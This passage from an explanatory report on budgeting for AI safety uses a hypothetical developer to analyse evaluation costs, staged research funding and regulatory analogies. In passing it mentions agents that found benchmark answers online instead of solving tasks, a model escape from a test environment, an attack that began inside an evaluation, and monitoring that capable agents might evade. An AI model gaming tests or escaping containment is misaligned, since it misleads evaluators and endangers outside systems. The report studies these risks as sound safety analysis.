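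Greenfield and Partnoy consider the company's higher rate largely rational, but Gollier's argument suggests that some of it is a mistake. The risk of a design fault has little to do with the state of the economy, so a company that discounts crash losses at its average cost of capital is using the wrong rate even by its own shareholders' standards. The company could close that part of the gap by changing the rate in its spreadsheet. The part caused by harm the company never pays for would remain, and closing it would take a change in the law, in insurance or in what customers demand.

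Competition between developers can also keep spending low. Suppose Larkfield and a rival must each decide whether to delay a release for a month of extra tests. After costs, the tests are worth 5 million dollars to each company that runs them. If only one company delays, it loses 8 million dollars in sales to the other.

| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | Larkfield gains 5 million | Larkfield loses 3 million |
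| Larkfield doesn't test | Larkfield gains 8 million | Larkfield gains nothing |

Whatever the rival does, Larkfield earns 3 million dollars more by skipping the tests. The rival is in the same position, so both skip them and gain nothing, although each would have gained 5 million dollars if both had tested. This could happen even if every number in their forecasts were correct. The result depends on how many customers an early release attracts, and both companies would test if only 4 million dollars of sales were at stake. The problem also occurs outside AI. Greenfield and Partnoy mention critics who blamed competitive pressure for Boeing's rush to finish the 737 MAX.

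The third cause is a shortage of qualified people. Hoang and colleagues point out that good projects compete for skilled staff as well as capital. If Larkfield approves 3 million dollars for an incident team but can hire only half the team, next year's accounts will show 1.5 million spent, and an outsider could easily mistake the unspent money for a lack of interest.

All these causes lead to a small budget, but other evidence could tell them apart:

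| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Managers who see the expected value and the range fund more safety work than managers who see only the most likely value | The longer proposal may simply look more professional |
| Losses that fall on outsiders | Spending rises after courts or insurers make the company bear more of the harm, while its estimates of the total harm stay the same | The new rule may also have drawn managers' attention to the risk |
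| Competition | Testing gets shorter when a rival announces a release, and longer when rivals accept the same requirement | Later models may need different tests |
| Shortage of people | Approved posts stay empty while the pay on offer rises | The company may be too selective or slow to hire |

A company can test whether forecast error affects its safety spending without waiting for outside events. Larkfield could give the same five proposals to two randomly chosen groups of managers and compare how they divide the 20 million dollars. One group would see most likely values, and the other would see expected values and ranges. If both groups fund the same safety work, better forecasts are unlikely to change the budget much. If they fund different safety work, forecast error matters, although the other causes may also affect spending. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can compare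 a developer's job advertisements and testing periods before and after a rival's release.

### The British rule of gross disproportion

British law deals with some of these problems by not letting employers weigh safety like any other investment. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to show this, and can't use a shortage of money as a defence.

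Neither the Act nor the court set a threshold for gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has no fixed formula, but it suggested factors in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the cost could be up to 3 times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

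Suppose a safeguard would cost Larkfield $4 million and prevent an expected $1 million of harm to the public, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.25. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. If Larkfield had to spend up to 2 times the expected harm prevented, its limit would be $2 million and it could still refuse the safeguard. With a factor of 10, the limit would be $10 million and the safeguard would be compulsory.

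Critics object that this wastes money. At a factor of 10, a company may have to spend 10 million dollars to prevent 1 million dollars of harm, when the same sum might have prevented far more elsewhere. The waste is worst where engineers are scarce, because engineers who install a poor safeguard can't work on a good one. The rule also doesn't correct a bad estimate. If Larkfield assumes that an incident is impossible, its estimate of the expected harm is zero, and multiplying that by 10 has no effect.

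Fairness is a better defence of the factor than uncertainty. The company chooses the risk and keeps the profit, while workers and the public may be hurt without having agreed to that arrangement. People sometimes defend the factor as a margin for uncertainty, but this argument is weak because a noisy estimate can be too high as easily as too low, and shrinkage would lower the highest estimates.

A multiplier also makes sense for a company that counts only its own losses. Larkfield would bear 400 million dollars of a billion-dollar loss, so it would have to multiply its own loss by 2.5 to get the full harm. The British rule applies its factor to an estimate that already includes all the harm to other people. A developer that borrowed the rule would need to establish whose losses its estimate includes before choosing a factor, or it might adjust for the harm to other people twice.

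## Budgeting for evaluations before a model is released

Larkfield's safety staff want $2 million to test the company's next model before customers can use it. Economists call the worth of such a test the value of information, which is how much the test is expected to improve the decision that follows it.

### What a test result is worth

To estimate the value of a test, a company lists the decisions the result could change, the chance of each result, and the cost of each mistake. It then compares the expected cost if it acts on the result with the expected cost if it makes its best decision without the test.

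Suppose the new model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that would cost 400 million dollars after release. Retraining the model with stronger safeguards would remove the flaw for 30 million. Releasing it without retraining has an expected cost of 20 million dollars (5 percent of 400 million), so without a test Larkfield would release it rather than spend 30 million on retraining.

Larkfield could add a test that finds 70 percent of flaws but gives a false alarm on 10 percent of sound models. It would retrain the model after every alarm.

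| What happens | Probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a flaw and the test finds it | 3.5 percent | 30 million dollars | 1.05 million dollars |
| The model has a flaw and the test misses it | 1.5 percent | 400 million dollars | 6 million dollars |
| The model is sound but the test gives an alarm | 9.5 percent | 30 million dollars | 2.85 million dollars |
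| The model is sound and the test finds nothing | 85.5 percent | 0 | 0 |
| All outcomes | 100 percent | | 9.9 million dollars |

The test lowers the expected cost from 20 million dollars to 9.9 million, so the test is worth up to 10.1 million, about five times what the staff have asked for. A reviewer who considers only that a flaw is unlikely would value the test at nothing.

About 73 percent of alarms would be false. Retraining is still the right response to an unexplained alarm, because a 27 percent chance of losing 400 million dollars is an expected loss of 108 million. But Larkfield should investigate first. A follow-up test that always distinguished real flaws from false alarms would save it about 22 million dollars per alarm on average, so the evaluation budget should include a reserve that testers can spend only after an alarm.

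The value of the test also depends on how likely a flaw seemed beforehand.

| Chance of a flaw | Best decision without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Release | 4 million dollars | 4 million dollars | 0 |
| 2 percent | Release | 8 million dollars | 5.8 million dollars | 2.2 million dollars |
| 5 percent | Release | 20 million dollars | 9.9 million dollars | 10.1 million dollars |
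| 10 percent | Retrain | 30 million dollars | 16.8 million dollars | 13.2 million dollars |
| 30 percent | Retrain | 30 million dollars | 30 million dollars | 0 |

If Larkfield initially put the chance of a flaw at 1 percent, an alarm would raise it to only 6.6 percent. The expected loss would then be 26 million dollars, less than the 30 million cost of retraining, so Larkfield would still release the model. If it started at 30 percent, it would retrain even after a clean result. The test is useful only if its result could change the decision, so it is worth most to a company that is undecided between releasing and retraining.

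A budget request can fail if it leaves out harm to other people. If outsiders would bear 240 million of the 400 million dollars in harm and Larkfield counted only its own 160 million, it would value the test at 1.7 million, less than the test costs.

The detection rate of 70 percent is probably the least reliable number here. Larkfield could check it by planting known flaws in copies of an older model and counting how many the testers find, although a new model may have flaws that nobody has thought of planting.

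### Tests that can't change a decision

By this measure, an evaluation that can't change any decision is worth nothing. If Larkfield has promised the model to a large customer for 1 March and will deliver it whatever the testers find, the 2 million dollars can't improve the release decision. Before approving the money, the finance staff can ask whoever decides on the release which result would make them delay it. If no result would, Larkfield should either make the release depend on the results or spend the money elsewhere.

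Several developers could settle in advance how to respond to a failed test, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. They resume only after reaching safety thresholds. Such a rule makes it much harder to ignore a bad result, but it also leads to pauses after false alarms. With a test like Larkfield's, it would stop a sound model in almost three out of four cases, unless it left time for a follow-up.

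An evaluation that won't affect the release can still be worth paying for. It can show the incident team what to watch for, meet a customer's contract, give researchers a result to build on or inform people outside the company. METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Governments and rivals can use that estimate even if Anthropic changes nothing. Larkfield should name the intended use when it pays for such work, because otherwise almost any test could be justified as useful to somebody.

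### What evaluations cost

Computing is the easiest cost to look up. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars running AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). An evaluation cost an average of 13 dollars on the cheapest benchmark and over 450 dollars on the most expensive. They skipped one model on the most expensive benchmark because they expected that evaluation to cost about 20,000 dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same project's data and puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks at roughly 800 dollars.

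A higher price doesn't guarantee a better result. Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run one combination of model and supporting software on a web-browsing benchmark and $1,577 to run another, but the two differed in accuracy by only two percentage points.

Testing models on harder tasks costs far more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to 300 dollars and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two in a run that cost roughly 20,000 dollars. When Epoch AI gave the same model more attempts and larger budgets, the number of solved problems rose to five and the total computing cost passed 220,000 dollars.

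The cheapest solution to any of the three additional problems cost 363 dollars, so a limit of 300 dollars would have excluded every solution. A safety test with that limit could likewise miss something dangerous that a model can do only at a higher cost, and a criminal group might be willing to pay more. The share of flaws that a test finds therefore depends partly on how much the tester spends on each attempt.

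Staff time often costs more than computing. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the task. At Larkfield's average staff cost of 300,000 dollars a year, nine such weeks would cost about 52,000 dollars, more than the computing for all 21,730 runs.

Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed. In a safety test, a broken browser could make a dangerous model look harmless. Some scores were also too high because agents found the answers online instead of solving the task. One piece of supporting software contained examples from the test, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. The team used a language model to search the records and checked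 a sample of its findings by hand.

Questions written by experts are another expense, and there can be a conflict of interest when an AI developer pays for them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for an earlier mathematics test, owns them, and has access to all the solutions except those to a set that Epoch AI holds back. Outsiders have less reason to trust a score when the company being tested can see the answers.

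### Timing people on the same tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so it needs people to do the tasks, which becomes expensive as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Suppose three professionals, each paid 100 dollars an hour, did all 31 tasks. This would cost about 74,000 dollars if each task took eight hours, and about 1.5 million dollars if each took 160 hours, roughly a month of work.

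Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* used a cheaper arrangement to measure how well people do on Epoch's earlier mathematics test. It offered each participant 150 dollars for four and a half hours, plus prizes totalling 10,000 dollars for the top performers. Those terms work for an afternoon of problems, but few professionals would accept them for a month of work.

Estimates of a model's time horizon can be wrong if the human task times behind them are inaccurate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because participants know less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Critics have also asked whether the participants had enough incentive to work fast. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post that calculates time horizons differently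 from METR, its author concedes that the results are quite sensitive to the human times. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon would be only 35.9 minutes.

### Keeping the test contained

A tester has to give a model enough freedom to show what it can do without letting it reach real systems. In Epoch AI's mathematics test, the model works in one isolated container and the program that checks its proofs runs in another, both without network access. Because the model can't look anything up online, it gets an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

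Flawed test environments have led to incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face that began inside an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Outside testers are also targets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year.

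The risk that a test itself causes harm belongs in its budget. If Larkfield's test environment has a 1 percent chance of letting the model out and causing 50 million dollars of damage, the test has an additional expected cost of 0.5 million. Better containment that removed four fifths of that risk for 0.3 million would pay for itself. (Responding to an escape is a separate cost, which belongs in the incident budget.)

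### Why last year's evaluation budget is a poor guide

Evaluations need tasks that challenge the newest model, and those tasks keep getting longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. If evaluation tasks have to grow at the same rate, they become 3.6 times as long in a year on the slower trend and about 17 times as long on the faster one. As the tasks get longer, it costs more to time people completing them.

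Computing for evaluations doesn't necessarily get cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because newer models do much more computation per answer. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold.

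A company testing its newest model faces a rising price, even though the price of last year's abilities is falling. These growth rates are rough, since only a handful of models set a record on each benchmark. Across all models, old and new, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or increased.

To see what this does to a budget, suppose Larkfield divides its 2 million dollars as follows, and only the first two items grow.

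| Item | This year | Next year, slow growth | Next year, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 0.4 million dollars | 1.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Timing people | 0.3 million dollars | 1.1 million | 5.1 million |
| Expert time | 0.8 million dollars | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Secure test environment | 0.5 million dollars | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Total | 2 million dollars | 3.6 million | 13.6 million |

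If the finance staff added 5 percent to this year's budget, they would offer 2.1 million dollars. The testers would then have to use easier tasks, run fewer attempts, or guess how long the tasks take people instead of measuring it, and the report might look much the same as last year's.

However, rising costs don't always justify a larger budget. If the evaluation cost 13.6 million dollars, that would be more than the 10.1 million it is worth, unless the stakes had grown too. Larkfield would do better to run fewer long tasks, estimate how long most tasks take humans, as METR does, and accept a less precise result. Paying for more long tasks does improve precision. After METR raised the number from 14 to 31, the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times.

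Tests also become less useful as solutions to their problems are published. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems that were unsolved in August, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn published solutions during training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing those models only on the remaining problems. Larkfield can keep its own test questions secret, which should make them last longer, but it still needs money to replace them.

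### How long testing lasts

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days, for both its staff and outside groups. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Running tasks in parallel can shorten an evaluation without reducing the amount of testing. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of machines to cut an evaluation from weeks to hours. But some steps are hard to speed up. One attempt at a mathematics problem in Epoch AI's test can take three days, and timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. When testers find a flaw, somebody has to understand it, repair it and test the model again. A few days may be enough to run every automated test but leave no time to act on a bad result, in which case the tests are of little use.

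A company can decide how long to test by comparing the value of another week of testing with its cost. Suppose another week would raise the share of flaws that Larkfield's test finds from 70 to 80 percent. There is a 0.5 percent chance that the extra week of testing catches a flaw, and catching it saves 370 million dollars (the 400 million loss minus the 30 million repair), so the week is worth 1.85 million. Larkfield should keep testing if a week's delay would cost less than that in lost sales, and release the model if it would cost more. A company that fixes the release date first and gives the testers whatever time is left never makes this comparison.

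Delay can easily be the largest cost of an evaluation. If the 2 million dollar test delayed the release by a month and cost Larkfield 8 million dollars in sales, the total would be 10 million, and the test would barely be worth running. Testing early versions during training would find some flaws before they could delay the release.

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more time for testing among the benefits he expected. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

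Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons in a single day.

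A developer that slows down alone can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is why Amodei also wants laws that bind everyone. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders. According to The Decoder's summary, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again lists testing and auditing among its proposed principles for legislation.

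### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testing before a release used to be arranged informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had piloted such tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits but had made no formal commitment.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuous access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

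Anthropic announced the details of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

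These evaluators' independence is open to doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, unlike banks, which don't choose their regulators. CNA also reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes some protections: evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, and METR's embedded staff keep their work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

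Redactions limited what the public could learn from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's research. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have shown others how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also said the review was separate from the new embedded evaluators. An evaluation like this can still improve the company's decisions, because its managers can read the redacted evidence.

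Few developers would add an 11-week review to the end of a release schedule. Evaluators who follow a model through its training can do much of the work before the model is finished, which should reduce the delay. But a permanent team is expensive for a small company. At Larkfield's average staff cost, six evaluators would cost 1.8 million dollars a year, almost the whole evaluation request. If the evaluators are to be financially independent, someone other than Larkfield has to pay them, and Larkfield would still have to provide equipment and staff time. A company with 200 employees might start with one narrow outside investigation before each release, under a contract that gives the evaluators the right to publish.

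## Funding small and early safety work in stages

Larkfield's two cheapest requests are the original monitoring pilot, at 0.5 million dollars, and the early research project, at 1.5 million. Each would cost less than a tenth as much as the new feature. Their low cost ought to help them get funded, but a small project can be passed over for a large one with a worse benefit-cost ratio, because getting a project approved takes much the same work whatever its size.

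### The fixed cost of approval

Someone has to write the proposal, estimate the benefits, answer the finance staff's questions and present the case at a meeting. Suppose this takes $100,000 of staff time at Larkfield, or about four months of one person's work. An engineer there wants to spend $50,000 on better logs of what the company's AI agents do, and these logs should prevent $150,000 in losses.

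| | Better logs | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50,000 dollars | 20 million dollars |
| Expected benefit | 150,000 dollars | 30 million dollars |
| Ratio before the cost of approval | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ratio after the cost of approval | 1.0 | 1.49 |

The cost of approval barely reduces the gain from the feature, but it cancels the entire gain from the logs. In general, if approval costs F and a project has a ratio of R, the project is worth proposing only if it costs more than F / (R − 1). At Larkfield, that threshold is 50,000 dollars for a ratio of 3 and 200,000 dollars for a ratio of 1.5.

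Senior managers also have limited time, so it can be sensible for them to ignore small proposals. If an hour of the chief executive's attention raises the feature's return by 1 percent, that hour is worth 300,000 dollars, twice the total benefit of the logs. Small projects therefore need to go to someone else with the authority to approve them.

Rounding can also hide small benefits. If Larkfield's accounts are in millions of dollars to one decimal place, a benefit of 40,000 dollars appears as 0.0. Thirty such projects are worth 1.2 million dollars together, but their rounded benefits add up to zero. The finance staff can avoid this by adding the benefits before rounding.

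### The American rule for disaster grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had this problem on a national scale. It gives American states and towns grants for work, such as improving drainage, that reduces damage from future disasters. The law requires this work to be cost-effective, which FEMA interprets as a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1. For years it demanded a full analysis from almost every applicant.

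*The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness* (Miller, Clancy and colleagues, 2023) cites independent estimates that such programmes save an average of 4 to 6 dollars for every dollar spent. But a town may struggle to prove this for a single drainage project, because it needs flood records, engineering estimates and often a consultant, whose analysis can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a project costs 200,000 dollars and has benefits of 400,000, paying 300,000 for the analysis lowers the overall ratio of benefits to costs from 2 to 0.8.

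Rural towns may have a further disadvantage. The analysis counts mainly damage to physical property, and they have fewer buildings close together to protect.

The pass mark also discouraged careful estimates. Because FEMA gave no credit for a ratio above 1, many applicants seem to have stopped counting benefits once they reached it. In one 2020 competition, the 22 projects FEMA selected for further review had an average ratio of 3.5, while the 377 it did not select averaged 5.2.

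It is less clear how much the paperwork affected who got the money. Miller and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the theory that the paperwork keeps poorer communities from applying. States also choose which local applications to forward, so some never reach FEMA.

Most of the other civilian agencies in the study do not require a formal analysis for small projects. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires one only when an airport wants more than $10 million to increase its capacity. In 2023, FEMA began letting applicants to two of its programmes submit a written narrative instead of a full analysis, a change it explained in *Demonstrating Cost-Effectiveness for Projects Less than $1 Million* (2023). The Washington Military Department's *Flood BCA Guidance* notes that FEMA extended the policy in 2024.

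The narrative doesn't lower the standard. According to *FEMA Releases Application Support Material for HMA Projects Under $1 Million*, a notice from the floodplain managers' association ASFPM, the applicant documents the costs, past disasters and expected reduction in risk, and FEMA estimates the ratio. This moves the calculation to people who do it regularly. FEMA also publishes standard benefits for common projects. At the time of the 2023 study, it valued the benefit of buying a repeatedly flooded property at 323,000 dollars, so a town that could buy one for less needed no further proof that the purchase was cost-effective.

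The benefit-cost test also became harder to pass in April 2025, when the White House budget office raised the discount rate for these analyses from 3.1 percent back to 7 percent, as FEMA's overview, *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explains. Suppose a project costs 1 million dollars and prevents 60,000 dollars of damage a year for 30 years. Its ratio is 1.16 at the lower rate and 0.74 at the higher one, so the change alone would disqualify it. The overview says that FEMA never waives the requirement. It lists the full and streamlined analyses but leaves out the narrative, so a town that starts there could easily miss the easier route.

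*Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms that FEMA still generally requires applicants to analyse costs and benefits. The paperwork also still takes a long time. In *FY 26 Pre-Disaster Mitigation (PDM) Congressionally Directed Spending (CDS) Grant Program* (2026), FEMA estimates an average of 375 hours per response, even though Congress had already chosen the 125 projects by name. At Larkfield's average staff cost, that would come to about 54,000 dollars.

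A simpler form does not help if the fund is cancelled. In April 2025, FEMA cancelled one of the two programmes that first accepted narratives. It reopened the programme with 1 billion dollars in March 2026, after a judge had twice ordered it to act (CBS News, *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order*, 2026).

Larkfield could copy most of FEMA's system. Engineers would describe any safety project under $250,000 on one page, and the finance staff would estimate its benefit-cost ratio from a list of standard values, such as the cost of an hour's outage.

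### Deciding after a pilot

A shorter form won't be enough to save the early research project, because the research will probably fail. Suppose the researchers reduce their request to a 1 million dollar pilot, which has a 10 percent chance of showing that their way of detecting hidden behaviour works. Extending the method to all of Larkfield's models would cost another 20 million dollars. It would yield 150 million if the method works and nothing if it doesn't. (These are present values, so the hurdle rate has already reduced them.)

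If Larkfield commits all 21 million dollars at the start, its expected benefit is 15 million and it loses 6 million on average. If it waits for the pilot and continues only after a success, the result is very different:

expected gain = 10 percent × (150 million − 20 million) − 1 million = 12 million dollars

The difference of 18 million is the option value. In nine cases out of ten, Larkfield learns that the method doesn't work and keeps the 20 million.

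Waiting also makes the decision depend less on a guess about how likely the method is to work. Committing all the money at once is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 14 percent, whereas starting with a perfectly reliable pilot is worthwhile if it is at least 0.8 percent. A CFO who thinks the researchers' 10 percent estimate is three times too high should therefore reject the full programme but still approve the pilot.

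Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a working method has an 80 percent chance of passing this pilot, and a useless one has a 20 percent chance.

| What happens | Probability | Gain or loss after the pilot | Contribution to expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works and the pilot shows it | 8 percent | 130 million dollars | 10.4 million dollars |
| The method works but the pilot misses it | 2 percent | 0 | 0 |
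| The method is useless but looks good | 18 percent | −20 million dollars | −3.6 million dollars |
| The method is useless and the pilot shows it | 72 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the pilot | 100 percent | | −1 million dollars |
| Total | | | 5.8 million dollars |

The pilot is still worth running, though the gain has fallen by half. After a good result, the method has only a 31 percent chance of working. Larkfield should go ahead anyway, because the expected benefit is 31 percent of 150 million, or 46 million, which is more than twice the cost. If useless methods looked good 40 percent of the time, the gain from the pilot would fall to 2.2 million, and it would disappear at about 52 percent.

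A single-number estimate doesn't show why a pilot is valuable. A project that also cost 20 million dollars to enlarge but was certain to yield 15 million would have the same expected benefit as the research project. No pilot could make it worth funding, because Larkfield would already know that it would lose 5 million. The research project is worth a pilot because its outcome is uncertain and Larkfield can choose not to enlarge it if the pilot goes badly.

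Waiting is a mistake when success is likely and delay would greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose the method has an even chance of working, and the danger comes sooner, so a year's delay would halve the benefit to 75 million dollars. Committing at once would gain 54 million on average, while running a perfectly accurate pilot before deciding would gain only 26.5 million.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, developed a general theory of funding projects in stages. In their model, the funder can review the project continually as new information arrives, so the rule for funding the current stage has to account for all the decisions that may follow. It can therefore make sense to pay for the next stage of a project that will probably never be finished. Management writers call this reasoning "real options". One of them, Rita McGrath,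 argued in the 1990s that a company can accept many failures if it keeps each one cheap.

### Projects that nobody stops

Unlike an option to buy a share, which expires on a fixed date, a research project can continue for as long as someone funds it. The people who know the project best usually believe in it, and an unclear result lets them ask for more time. If Larkfield expanded the project whatever the pilot showed, it would be back to losing 6 million dollars on average. With the less reliable pilot, ignoring about half of the bad results would eliminate the gain.

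The case for repeating the pilot after a bad result is weak. The bad result lowers the chance that the method works from 10 to 2.7 percent, and a good result from a second, equally reliable pilot would only bring it back to 10 percent. Larkfield needs more than 13 percent to justify spending 20 million dollars, so it would have to run a third pilot as well. Even if the errors in each pilot were unrelated, trying again would gain less than 1 million dollars on average, compared with 5.8 million for the first attempt. The errors are probably related when the same team repeats the same experiment, which weakens the case further. A company can still approve one extension after another, because 1 million always looks cheap beside a possible 150 million.

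A stopping rule states in advance what result a project needs to continue. Larkfield's rule for the detection method might look like this:

| Review | Total spent | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 0.25 million dollars | The team has trained small models that reliably hide a known fact |
| After 12 months | 1 million dollars | The method catches 70 percent of hidden facts in models that another team trained, with false alarms in at most 5 percent of honest ones |
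| After 18 months | 5 million dollars | It catches at least half of the hidden facts planted in a copy of Larkfield's newest model |

The last review comes partway through the 20 million dollar expansion, so a method that works only in small models costs Larkfield 5 million instead of 21 million. Someone outside the project should judge the results. The researchers should also know that they will have other work if the project ends. Otherwise, they will have a strong reason to present a bad result as promising.

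Rules like this sometimes end good projects. The less reliable pilot misses a working method in 2 percent of cases, and each miss means forgoing 130 million dollars, so the expected loss is 2.6 million. Larkfield can recover some of this by keeping the code and notes, and by agreeing what would reopen the project, such as another laboratory getting the method to work. A request from the original team for more time shouldn't be a reason to reopen it.

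The rule also has to be based on a measure of how well the monitoring pilot works. Six months without a prevented incident wouldn't show that the pilot had failed, so Larkfield could plant suspicious actions in the traffic and count how many the software flags.

### What a small pilot can reveal about AI

Some AI safety questions are cheap to study because answering them doesn't require the most capable model. A mathematician can look for a proof with almost no computing. Other researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines Lab offers computing credits for such work in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). One of its suggested questions is whether extra training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them. A small team could study this by training a few versions of a model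 and comparing their scores on both skills.

Other results require access that few people have. OpenAI argues that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, while outsiders can test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is useful.

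| Question | What a small pilot can show | What needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring software notice harmful actions? | How many planted actions it flags | Whether a more capable agent can evade it |
| Can a method detect what a model hides? | Whether it finds hidden facts in small models | Whether it works on the newest model |
| Does a training method make models behave better? | Whether behaviour improves in a small model | Whether the improvement survives a full-scale training run |
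| Does a dangerous ability appear as models grow? | Whether the test itself works | The answer, which requires the large model |

Tests on small models can make a safety technique look more or less useful than it would be on larger ones. A detection method may work only because the small model hides things clumsily, and a safeguard may seem pointless because the problem it addresses appears only in larger models. A developer can check an early result on its own newest model fairly cheaply, so it has less excuse than a university for going straight from a small model to full-scale use.

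### A reserved pool for small grants

Larkfield could set aside 2 million dollars a year for research grants of up to 100,000 dollars and let a small panel choose the projects. Normal approval costs 100,000 dollars per project, so the paperwork for 20 projects of the maximum size would cost as much as the research. With a pool, Larkfield would spend 100,000 dollars once to approve the total. If a two-page application and a quick review then cost 5,000 dollars per grant, all the paperwork, including the initial approval, would cost 200,000 dollars.

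Funding a pool of projects also makes it harder to dismiss research on the grounds that its most likely value is zero. If each project has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth expanding, the most likely number of successes is zero for one project but two for 20 independent projects, which have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The projects have to be different, since 20 versions of one idea could all fail together.

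Quick approval means less scrutiny, and panel members may favour their friends. Larkfield could publish every award internally with a short reason. It could also require normal approval for anything above 100,000 dollars, so that teams wanting more money have to show results from their first grant.

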